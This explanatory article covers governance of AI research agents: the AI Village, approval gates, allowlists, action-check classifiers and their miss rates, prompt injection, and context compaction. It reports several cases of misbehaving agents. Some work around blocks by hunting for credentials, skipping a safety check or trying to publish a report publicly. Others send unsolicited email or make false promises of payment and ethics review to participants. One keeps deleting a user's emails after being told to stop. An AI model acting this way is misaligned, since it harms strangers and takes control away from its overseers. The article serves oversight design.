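# Rules for AI agents in research: external actions, human sign-off and responsibility for what is published

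## Research agents and the rules written for them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account, and takes many steps towards a goal. Researchers use agents to search the literature, write code, run analyses, draft papers and sometimes write to people outside the project. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its own mistakes, for example by running the wrong analysis or sending the wrong email, before anybody has read its output. Research groups, individual scientists, journals and preprint servers have therefore started writing rules about what agents may do and who is responsible for it.

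An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it its goal and accounts, and can stop it. The agent's protocol is all the rules, permissions and approval steps that the operator applies to it. Much of a protocol consists of standing rules, which apply to everything the agent does until somebody changes them. An instruction for a single task lapses when the task ends.

### How an agent runs

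For decades, people used "agent" to mean different things. The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Having a goal implies that the loop eventually stops. Willison deliberately left out who sets the goal, because in some systems another model sets it. An operator may therefore never have seen the instruction that an agent is following.

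*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer who works on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, describes the loop step by step. A program around the model, often called the harness, assembles a text called the prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a request, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message that requests no tool. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

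The model only produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software, carries out every action the model requests on a disk or a network. An operator can therefore put a rule in the prompt, where the model may or may not follow it, or in the harness, which can block requests that break it.

Bolin also points out that an agent's output is more than its closing message. If the agent reports that it created a file, the file itself is part of the work. Somebody who checks only the message is relying on the agent's account of what it did, which can be wrong.

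Each item in a Codex prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The system role ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. In general, a system prompt is the standing text an operator places before everything else the model reads, and standing rules usually go there. A model can still disregard the system prompt despite its higher rank.

Agents are also limited by length. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Each tool result makes the prompt longer, so a long job will eventually overflow the window. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter stand-in once it passes a certain length. A passing remark the user made three hours earlier survives only if the stand-in includes it. Agents that work for weeks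 need a more durable record, usually notes they write for themselves and reread at the start of the next session.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on models from competing companies share a group chat and pursue goals in the real world. The nonprofit Sage runs it, according to *AI Village*, a page where the research training programme MATS recruits fellows to study the project. It has run on weekdays since 1 or 2 April 2025 (the organisers' pages give different dates).

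The Village has grown, so any figure for its size needs a date. It opened with four agents running two hours a day. According to the timeline kept by AI Digest, the Sage project that publishes the experiment, the daily running time rose to three hours on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* still gave four hours in June 2026, with over 15 agents. A July copy of the same text on the AI Village blog gives eight hours, from nine to five Pacific time. By late August the AI Village organisers counted 27 agents, each a different model, and another 11 in a side Village open to humans.

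Each agent has its own Linux computer with an internet connection and may install any software it likes. It also has a Google Workspace account, which includes email and works as a login on many other sites. Some agents have used theirs to join Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful. Each agent also has a GitHub account in an organisation where the agents store their code and can publish websites. These tools let an agent take many external actions, meaning actions whose effects reach people, systems or public records outside the project, but the rules limit which of these it may take. After the agents sent unsolicited emails in 2025, for example, the organisers added an approval gate for messages to strangers, a point at which the agent must stop until a person, or a rule set by a person, lets the action through.

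A Village agent's prompt has three parts. The organisers write the first, which describes the agent's situation, tools and current goal, and gives a helpdesk address for contacting the organisers. Some models get extra lines in this part because of mistakes they kept making. The Gemini agents, for instance, have a rule never to make more than one tool call in a response. The second part is the agent's memory, which the agent writes. The third is a record of recent chat messages, the agent's latest actions and the reasoning behind them.

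After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to note whatever it will need later. The note goes at the end of the agent's memory, and a new session starts from there. When the memory grows too long, the agent must condense it. The memory carries over between goals, so an agent can be working from notes that are many months old.

Some information is lost when agents' memories are repeatedly summarized. According to Binksmith, an agent will sometimes drop the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), the writer Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes a worse loss. She writes that conclusions survive the repeated summaries while the doubts attached to them disappear. In one game, the agents voted out a player after a technical failure. An administrator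 told them the next day that the failure had been real, but they let the vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that the player had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

The agent's own notes sit in the same prompt as the operator's instructions, and a correction that a human makes in the chat lasts only as long as the notes preserve it accurately. To make a correction permanent, the operator has to put it somewhere the agent does not rewrite.

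Humans rarely step in, by design. The organisers send a message at the start of each goal and then, by their own estimate, one to four steering messages a week. They use these to pause the Village for repairs, clear up reasonable confusion about the set-up, or sometimes pull agents back when they have strayed far from the goal. The estimate dates from when the Village ran 20 hours a week, half the present schedule, so even four messages a week meant one every five hours, shared among more than 15 agents. Until August 2025 any viewer could also write in the chat. Viewers' messages helped the early agents but also sent them on errands and pranks.

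Most researchers steer their agents much more closely. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports on one physician-scientist's agent over 306 days of 2026. The logs hold 15,220 messages in the user's role, or about 50 a day, though scheduled jobs may account for some of them. The Village is closer to a stress test than to a normal laboratory. It is useful here because its agents get so little steering that the written rules have to provide most of their guidance. Some of the agents' work has been ordinary research. In September 2025 they had to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. According to the summary on the AI Digest timeline, which a model wrote and which may contain errors, they collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed and then discovered that they had never included the experimental conditions.

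### Where the rules are written down

An agent's protocol is rarely contained in one document. Its rules may be spread over a lab policy, an institute's handbook, a file in a code repository and a system prompt, and a journal's terms also apply once there is a paper.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab policy | The head of the group, or a scientist working alone | Members of the group, and their agents through them | The head of the group corrects the work or withdraws access |
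| Institute handbook | Institute staff | Everyone who works there, though much of it is advice | For advice, usually nothing; for data and security rules, the institution's normal procedures |
| Instruction file in a repository | The project's developers | Any agent whose harness loads the file | Nothing automatic; a reviewer may reject the change |
| System prompt | The operator | The agents that receive it | Nothing automatic; the operator may correct, pause or stop the agent |
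| Journal or preprint terms | The publisher or server | The human authors | The journal or server may refuse, correct or withdraw the paper |

A lab policy can involve only one researcher, as in the set-up that Alzahrani describes, where the author was investigator, operator and rule-maker. The investigator kept responsibility for scientific decisions and external actions, and the workspace held 50 files of reusable procedures. The workspace notes define a "protocol" as any durable rule recorded for later use. Of 2,444 dated sections in those notes, 1,340 matched a list of governance words, but the list includes "bug" and "fixed", so the figure mostly shows that the notes recorded many errors and checks. It cannot show whether the rules worked, and the study has no independent assessment of safety or quality.

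Handbooks are written for the people who use agents. *Agentic AI in Research*, part of the engineering handbook of Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes research as a series of stages from literature review to drafting, with points where the researcher reviews the agent's work. Such a review counts as sign-off when a named person has had the chance to examine a particular action or output and decides to let it go ahead. The handbook also tells researchers to match an agent's autonomy to the stakes, but leaves them to judge the stakes. It is much firmer about data, and allows confidential material to go only to a service with an agreement that covers the material's level of confidentiality.

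An instruction file in a repository is written for the agent. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, which OpenAI contributed to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that such a file can specify where the relevant code is, which commands a coding agent should run, which files need special handling and what must be true before a change is complete. The format has no required fields. A large project can have many of these files, and the one nearest to the code in question takes precedence. OpenAI's main repository has 88, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page.

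All of this reaches the model as more text in the prompt, so a line in AGENTS.md that forbids an agent to touch a folder does not lock the folder. The format has spread widely, but an article from the Agentic AI Foundation itself warns that "adoption isn't evidence" that the files change what agents do on real tasks. System prompts have the same weakness and are harder for outsiders to examine. Sage, for example, does not publish the Village's system prompts, but it keeps a dated log of changes to prompts and tools. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* tells researchers to read that log before drawing conclusions about how the agents' behaviour has changed.

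Journals and preprint servers set terms for authorship, the status of being named as an author of a scholarly work, which carries both credit and accountability. They never deal with the agent itself. According to the Kempner Institute's summary, AI tools cannot be authors, the preprint server arXiv holds authors fully responsible for their content however they produced it, and authors must disclose significant use of generative AI. Disclosure means stating that AI was used in a work or wrote a message, and for what purpose.

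*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of a detailed statement on AI use. The statement lists the tasks AI helped with: converting the draft to another format, copyediting, writing code and documentation, analyzing the agents' logs, and editing tables and figures. It adds that the team verified AI outputs at each phase, which readers have to take on trust. Although agents in the study had produced research papers, only people appear in the list of contributions.

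### What a protocol has to settle

Whatever documents it consists of, a protocol sets out what the agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval, and who is responsible for the outcome. Many existing rules for research software, covering versions, licences, data security and reproducibility, also apply to agents. The Kempner Institute asks researchers to log an agent's prompts, code, data versions and random seeds, much as a careful lab would for any computation. But the software rules were developed for programs whose steps somebody had fixed in advance.

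Programmers decide what a statistics package may do alone when they write it, but an agent's actions are harder to settle in advance because each step depends on the result of the last. Access permissions can stop an agent from sending email altogether, but a plain permission to send covers both a note to a co-author and a pitch to fifty strangers. Technical barriers can also cover less than they appear to. The sandbox that Codex provides, a restricted area for running commands, covers only its own command-line tool. According to Bolin, tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

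Before agents, deciding to run a program also meant approving its steps, because the person starting it could read the code first. Someone who starts an agent approves only a goal. The agent's steps don't exist yet, so any approval of a particular step has to happen during the run. Code review is similar in that a colleague examines a change before the team merges it. But code review works because a bad change can wait in a queue or be reversed later, while an email can't be recalled once a stranger has read it.

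Accountability is the duty to explain an action or a result, correct it, and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Willison quotes an IBM training slide from 1979, "A computer can never be held accountable". That excludes the agent but doesn't settle which person is accountable. With a conventional program, the candidates are usually few, and the person who ran it knew roughly what it would do. With an agent, one person may have set the goal, another may have written the system prompt, and a company trained the model, and perhaps none of them foresaw the action or saw it happen. Under the Kempner Institute's handbook, researchers are responsible for what they publish or act on, however it came about. This is workable for a paper, since the names are on the first page, but a stranger who gets an email from an agent may not have the name of anyone responsible for it.

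## What counts as an external action

An action is external if it affects people, systems or public records outside the project, so an operator first has to decide where the project ends. A workable definition of the project includes the people who have agreed to work on it, the accounts and machines its operator controls, and the data it holds. A colleague who has never heard of the project is outside it, even if they work in the next office.

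Whether an action is external depends on where its effects land, not on the tool alone. An email to the agent's own operator is internal, but a terminal command that posts a comment on a stranger's website is external. The effects must also go beyond the traffic that any use of the internet creates, or every web search would be external. This distinction is easy to word badly. One version of the default instructions for OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent, requires the agent to ask before "anything that leaves the machine" but lets it search the web freely, although a search query leaves the machine too. A sensible reading is that ordinary use of a service open to everyone doesn't count as external unless it burdens the service or reveals private information.

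An agent can disclose a file just by reading it. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, points out that OpenClaw agents typically rely on a model run by an outside company, so the files and emails they can read may be sent to that company. Opening a confidential file is therefore a disclosure unless the project has an agreement with the company that covers the data, in which case the company is inside the boundary for that purpose.

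An internal step can also give an agent a new way to act externally. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes research agents that needed email, installed a bridge to the Proton Mail service, configured it and started sending messages. Installing the software affected only their own machine. The first message to an outsider was external, but by then the agents had set up a channel that their operators had not provided.

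### Irreversible, risky and public actions

An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo. If an agent deletes a project's only copy of its data, the loss is permanent, but it affects nobody outside the project. That deletion is also risky, meaning it could do serious harm. Deleting temporary files that nobody needs is just as irreversible but carries almost no risk.

An action can be risky without being irreversible or external. Suppose an agent edits an analysis script so that it silently drops a third of the measurements. The group may draw the wrong conclusion, but until it publishes, the damage stays within the group, and anyone who notices can restore the old script in seconds.

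A public action is one that anybody can see. Correcting a misspelt name on the project's website is public, harmless and easy to reverse. Public actions are nearly always external, since outsiders see the result, but many external actions are private. For example, privately booking an hour on another department's microscope is external because it takes a slot somebody else might have wanted, but it does little harm and the agent can cancel it.

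Rules often fail to distinguish these properties. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes controls at the point where an agent produces an irreversible side effect, and applies them to actions that an organisation has designated as high-risk. One of its two main examples is a software release, which a team can often roll back. Letting the organisation decide which actions are high-risk seems right, but the organisation still has to know which property it is screening for. For example, a list of irreversible actions will consist mostly of file deletions, which is little help if the organisation is worried about agents emailing strangers.

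External actions deserve their own category because mistakes in them can harm people who did not choose the risk, such as a stranger who receives an agent's email. A group that lets an agent work on the group's own files has chosen the risk and can keep backups.

### Where rules draw the line

In practice, whether an action counts as external depends mostly on five features: who it affects, whether they agreed to it, whether anyone can undo it, whose name it carries, and how many times the agent can repeat it.

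The effect on other people can be as small as the time they spend reading. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, written for a large open-source compiler project, calls a contribution "extractive" when reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. Contributors must therefore read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to. The policy covers bug reports and comments as well as code, and bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* gives the reason as a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025.

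Agreement usually has limits. Under GitHub's *Terms of Service*, anyone who makes a code repository public agrees that others may view and copy it. That agreement doesn't extend to receiving automated messages. LLVM's code is public, for example, but the project forbids automated messages unless a person has approved them.

Deleting the original is often not enough to undo an action. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that material erased from a project's history may survive in other people's copies, where the owner cannot remove it. If the material is a password, the owner can cancel it and make the surviving copies harmless, but nothing similar can be done for a volunteer's medical history.

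The name on an action determines whose reputation and commitments are at stake. An email sent under a professor's name can look like a promise from the professor's laboratory even if the professor never saw it. GitHub allows accounts that only run automated tasks, but a human must set up each one and accept responsibility for what it does.

An action that is acceptable once can become a nuisance when repeated. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit "automated excessive bulk activity", and its *Disrupting the Experience of Other Users* also prohibits meaningless issues (messages on a project's page that report a problem or make a request) and anything that causes excessive notifications. Neither prohibition sets a numerical limit, so an operator who approves emailing an author should specify how many emails the agent may send.

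### Ten actions in one small project

Suppose three researchers are testing whether a cheap colour-change kit can measure nitrate in well water, and whether householders read the colours correctly. Their agent has a browser, email and GitHub accounts, and a login for the university's purchasing system. The table classifies ten actions the agent might take on its own.

| Action | Who outside is affected, and did they agree? | Can the group undo it? | Whose name is on it? | What if the agent repeats it? | Class |
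|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Search services, which invite such use | Nothing to undo | Usually nobody's | Heavy traffic can burden a service | Internal |
| Data download | The host, and perhaps the people the data describe; the terms of use set what they agreed to | It can delete the files but may stay bound by the terms | Whoever accepts the terms | Large downloads cost the host money | Internal for open data, external if the agent must accept terms or apply |
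| Email asking an author for data | A stranger who did not ask for it | No | The researcher's | It becomes spam | External |
| Reply to an incoming email | Someone who invited an answer | No | The researcher's | Two automatic repliers can answer each other endlessly | External, often exempt |
| Issue on someone's GitHub project | Maintainers, who invite reports on their own terms | It can close the issue, but people may have read it | The account owner's | Maintainers lose hours | External |
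| Push (upload) to the group's public repository | Anyone who reads or copies the code | Only in part | The group's | Each push is another chance to leak something | External |
| Survey of volunteers | Volunteers, who must consent first | It can delete answers but not give back time | The researchers' and the university's | More people bear any mistake | External, with ethics review |
| Order for reagents | A supplier that wants the sale | Often, until dispatch | The university's | Spending and chemical stocks mount up | External |
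| Preregistration | Readers who rely on the record | It can add a correction, but a trace usually remains | All the investigators' | Rival plans defeat the purpose | External |
| Preprint submission | Readers, the server's moderators | Withdrawal usually leaves a trace | All the authors' | Moderators and readers face a flood | External |

Even in this project, sensible rules could differ on several rows, most clearly on emails. OpenClaw's stricter wording has the agent ask before sending any email. The current default, in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, lets the agent send whatever the user asked for and requires it to ask only before public or outbound actions that the user did not request. This avoids asking for the same permission twice. If a researcher has said "write to this author and ask for the nitrate readings", a second question adds little beyond a check of the wording. But if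 the instruction was only "get the nitrate readings", the agent chose to involve a stranger, and it is hard to say that the user requested that. The email is an external action under both rules, which differ only over which external actions need a fresh question.

The same template also lets an agent commit and push its own changes without asking. This is sensible for a private repository, but in a public one it conflicts with the template's rule about public actions. Our three researchers could let the agent push to a private copy and publish any changes themselves.

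How to treat a reagent order depends on what the group is buying. Few people would object to an agent having standing permission to reorder a listed buffer below a set price, because the supplier wants the sale and the group pays. New chemicals are different, because somebody has to store them safely and dispose of them. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues left purchasing to people. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed recipes for making protein without living cells, and it proposed so many extra ingredients that the team had it rank them. People then bought the ones they could get and added them to the list the model was allowed to use.

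A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers file, usually before they collect data, so that readers can check whether they changed their analysis afterwards. Filing one requires almost nothing from outsiders, but its value lies in the commitment, and an agent that files the wrong plan has publicly committed the investigators to it. Drafting a preregistration or a preprint is internal, so a rule can reasonably let an agent do everything up to submission, which is the external action.

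### Replies and other people's agents

The AI Village's approval rule covers contact with real people and posts on what the organisers call "human-centered websites". According to Binksmith, agents don't need approval to contact AIs outside the Village or to reply to people who wrote to them first. Both exemptions also appear in the later copy on the AI Village blog.

Replies are exempt because somebody who writes to an agent wants an answer, which removes most of the worry about unwanted mail. But they haven't agreed to whatever the answer contains. In the nitrate project, a householder might ask whether the water is safe for a baby, and the agent might say yes. That reply would be exempt, though it might be the most dangerous message the project ever sends. A reply can also copy in new people or attach somebody else's data. A narrower exemption would cover only an answer to the same person,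 on the question they raised, with no new promises, personal data or safety advice. The Village may not have needed one, since Binksmith describes incoming messages as infrequent and often unread, but a study that recruits from the public would get far more mail.

Contact with an outside AI can affect people, although the exemption for outside AIs is based on the idea that it does not. The AI's operator may pay for every message it processes and may read its logs, and the AI can pass information on to people.

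The agents tested this exemption in March 2026, when the organisers asked them to interact with agents outside the Village and let them choose how. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), another of the timeline's model-written summaries, describes the first half hour. The agents created three public repositories, listed themselves in several agent directories and opened more than 20 issues on other people's agent projects. They also found a registry of 50 agents and wrote to them directly through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents.

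The direct messages fit the exemption well, because the operators of those agents had published an address for such messages. The GitHub issues fit it badly, because the people who maintain a project normally read its issues, even if the project is an AI agent. A policy like LLVM's would have required a person to review each issue before it was filed. When 20 issues are spread over many projects, each maintainer receives only a few and doesn't see how large the campaign is.

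Some recipients welcomed the contact, so the run wasn't simply spam. One project offered the agents a demonstration, and another accepted Claude Opus 4.5, one of the Village's models, as a test subject for its memory tools. The run was also less orderly than the count suggests, because the agents repeatedly reported issues that didn't exist and had to check which of more than 30 attempts were real. An operator therefore can't rely only on an agent's own report of how many external actions it has taken.

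Later that week the agents tried to comment on an AI identity framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Email quarantines and website errors blocked them until an outside agent helped them submit the comment. An exemption based on the first recipient would not account for contact between agents that leads to a submission to a government body. A better exemption would cover messages to an address meant for agents, unless the agent is asking for something to be passed on to people.

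### An experiment on people

Tekofsky's *Research Robots* (2025) describes how the Village's experiment on human participants went wrong. Six models from four companies chose to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, also a model's summary, the design combined three factors into 18 conditions, with 90 versions of the material across five scenarios. The target of 126 participants would have put seven in each condition.

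The agents had no laboratory and no money to pay anyone, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented rooms and time slots for in-person sessions, and GPT-5 wrote a survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review board. GPT-5 never shared its survey, so the false promises stayed internal. If it had sent the link to one volunteer, it would have deceived a research participant with the same text.

The organisers sent three messages to stop the agents from misleading people about money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents could offer. The agents could not keep answers confidential because the Village is public, so an ordinary step such as saving the answers could expose them to anyone watching. The agents withdrew their promise of confidentiality and warned participants that their responses would be publicly viewable.

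The agents recruited participants by email and Twitter. Tekofsky reports that most of the addresses in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's email campaign were made up. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote to more than 25 professors at six American universities, with almost no result. The agents planned to assign the 39 participants to conditions by the last digit of their birth year. The survey collected that digit but never used it to assign anyone, so the experiment ran without its conditions. The plan would have failed anyway, because ten digits can't cover 18 conditions.

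Ethics review examines such plans before anyone takes part. In the United States, the federal regulation known as the Common Rule sets the requirements for government-funded studies, and many universities apply it more widely. An institutional review board, a committee with at least one member from outside the institution, checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given what the study could teach, and that participants are selected fairly. It also checks how the study will handle consent and privacy. Researchers must normally tell participants the purpose of the research, what taking part involves, the risks, how confidential their answers will be, whom to contact, and that they may refuse or stop. Many low-risk surveys of adults qualify for an exemption from full review, but most universities don't let researchers grant themselves one.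 After a board approves a study, changes generally need its approval before they take effect.

A board would probably have caught the promise of confidentiality by asking where the answers would be stored. It might well have missed that the survey left out the conditions, because the plan included them. To catch that, somebody had to take the survey and check the data it produced. The agents ran a pilot with themselves as the participants, but none of them noticed. This internal error affected 39 people outside the project, who gave their time to a study that could no longer answer its question.

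### Laboratory equipment

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a bad instruction to laboratory machinery can break instruments, use up materials that are hard to replace or put people in danger. These actions are risky and often irreversible, but they aren't automatically external. If the instrument and the samples belong to the project, wasting a sample harms only the project. The action becomes external when it takes time on a shared machine or endangers somebody in the building.

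Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent direct a real instrument at the University of Toronto. The instrument separates a chemical mixture and identifies its components by mass. Researchers had prepared a plate of 28 wells, 24 to test different ways of making a dye and four as controls. The agent had to choose which wells to measure, interpret the results and find the best method.

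Before the agent could start the campaign, a researcher had to approve its objective, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells it could use, and then switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent did not need approval for each measurement. In the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Software between the agent and the instrument checked every request.

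Those checks refused or deferred 12 requests; the agent made 465 tool calls in all. One request was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on permission for it. Six would have repeated an identical call or queued a well twice, and two would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment. The other three came when another session held the instrument or the instrument's queue was full, which is when one project's measurements can start to delay another's.

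About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit on injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the record, outside the approval step. The campaign used 20 injections, within its budget, but the instrument performed 32. The other 12, 11 of them made before the approval, did not count towards the limit.

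Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop during the physical campaign. Their checks controlled which requests reached the instrument but did not assess whether an experiment was chemically hazardous. That was tolerable while the agent was measuring samples that people had already prepared. The group's next step is to let the agent choose which reaction to prepare, and they suggest adding a hazard assessment before a researcher approves the limits.

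## Standing rules and what makes them hold

The instrument agent in Toronto could work unattended for hours because software checked its requests before they reached the instrument. Checking actions is one way to impose a standing rule. An operator can also tell the agent the rule, or withhold the accounts, credentials and network access that the agent would need to break it. Telling the agent takes almost no effort, so it is tempting to do only that.

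### What happens when an agent is about to break a rule

Suppose the agent in the nitrate project has a rule against writing to strangers. It needs well-water readings that a hydrologist at another university never published, and it concludes that asking the hydrologist is the quickest way to get them.

If the rule is only a line in the prompt, it makes the email less likely, but the harness still sends the email if the model generates the tool call. For blocking an action regardless of the model's output, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call.

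If the operator has not given the agent a way to send email, the model can still request the email, but the request fails. The agent may have no mail account, or the network may block the connection. The harness passes the error back to the model, which decides what to try next.

A common restriction is a network allowlist, which lists the only addresses the agent's programs may reach. According to Anthropic, a proxy outside the agent's sandbox enforces this list in Claude Code, and the operating system blocks any attempt to reach an unlisted address. The user can then refuse the attempt, allow it once or add the address permanently. NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in NemoClaw, which shows the operator the address, the port and the program making the request. An approval in NemoClaw survives restarts and lapses only when someone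 destroys and rebuilds the sandbox, so a hasty one can last for months.

An allowlist limits which sites an agent can reach, but the agent may be able to both read from and write to a listed site. If the list includes GitHub so that the agent can download code, an agent with an account can also open an issue there. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a stricter setting for OpenAI's Codex that allows only requests to fetch something and blocks requests to post, change or delete, even at listed addresses. This setting suits literature searches well, but data can still leak because an agent can include it in the web address it requests.

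An action check examines an agent's request, such as a request to send an email, and either allows or blocks it before it is carried out. The check can be a fixed test (such as whether the recipient is on a list), a second model, or a person.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, a classifier, to allow or block the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the harness first lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse. Most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the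 agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and brings in a person, or ends the run if there is no user interface.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

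Later tests produced very different figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 testers. It also reports that the check missed 7% of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In an outside test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because edits to project files skip the classifier.

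The choice of cases probably explains much of the gap. Some commands are obviously dangerous, such as one that wipes a production database, while others are ordinary and wrong only because they conflict with what the user wanted. Many research rules, including most rules about email, concern ordinary commands.

### Why neither telling nor withholding is enough

On Christmas Day 2025 the AI Village's agents, whose goal was to do random acts of kindness, sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers. The organisers responded by adding a line to the prompt against unsolicited email. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), Willison says he first thought this a poor solution because the organisers could have disabled the agents' Google Workspace accounts. He then realised that an agent with an open computer could use a browser to register for free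 webmail elsewhere. The organisers would therefore still have to tell the agents not to email people, even after disabling those accounts.

Withholding contact details would not have helped much either. Claude Opus 4.5 found the address of one recipient, Rob Pike, in the public record of a code change on GitHub. To prevent agents from finding any addresses online, the organisers would have had to cut them off from most of the web. That would have ended the experiment, because the organisers had given the agents email to see how well they run a shop or organise an event.

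A restriction also comes with no explanation. A refused connection looks to the agent like any other technical fault, and agents try to get round faults. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another failed a safety check before a software release and retried with an option that skipped the check. In a third case, which Anthropic reported later, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the action check blocked the attempt. With an instruction, these agents would at least have known which obstacles were deliberate.

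An instruction applies even to routes the operator never thought of, but it works only if the model follows it every time. A restriction works even if the model has lost or ignored the rule, but only on the routes the operator closed.

### How a written rule fails

Some rules fail because they are vague. One user told a Claude Code agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. A standing rule against "unsolicited email" is also vague, because an agent could reasonably take the hydrologist's address on a departmental web page as an invitation to write. Claude Code's auto mode classifier treats everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and an operator can write the same default into a prompt.

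Agents can also break a rule when doing so makes their goal easier to reach. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. The instructions prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from the original. Some agents cheated anyway, and they started before the harness had summarised anything, so the rules were still in their context. The task was to produce a program that behaved like the original, and copying was an easy way to do that.

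Text that an agent reads can contain instructions that divert it from its task. When somebody plants such text on purpose, it is called prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security Considerations*, guidance for people who run research workflows, points out that the danger is greater for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may take a wrong action and not just write wrong text. A project that feeds outside documents to an agent is an obvious target. The guidance recommends giving the agent few tools, each with a narrow function, since this is the main control available to a group without its own security infrastructure.

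Such attacks succeed far more often against some models than others. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, no attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with the checks switched off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review. The checks made a much larger difference for the OpenAI model because the Claude models already resisted nearly every attempt without them. An agent may also act on text that isn't hostile, such as a line on a data archive's page that reads "email the curator for the full set".

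### A rule lost in a summary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request ended "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this instruction on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and according to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), the summary that replaced the conversation lost the instruction. When the agent started deleting emails, Yue typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it by hand. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

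Yue gave compaction as the cause, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports this as Yue's explanation. Conflicting instructions may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as having earlier deleted all the "be proactive" lines Yue could find in the agent's files, and perhaps having missed some.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on this incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox and Yue's rule, let the harness summarise the conversation, and then sent a short message such as "continue". In 100 sessions the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but in 30 it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The rule survived the summary in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those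 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was lost (37%). When the user restated the rule in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session that the study describes, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which a late reminder may not undo.

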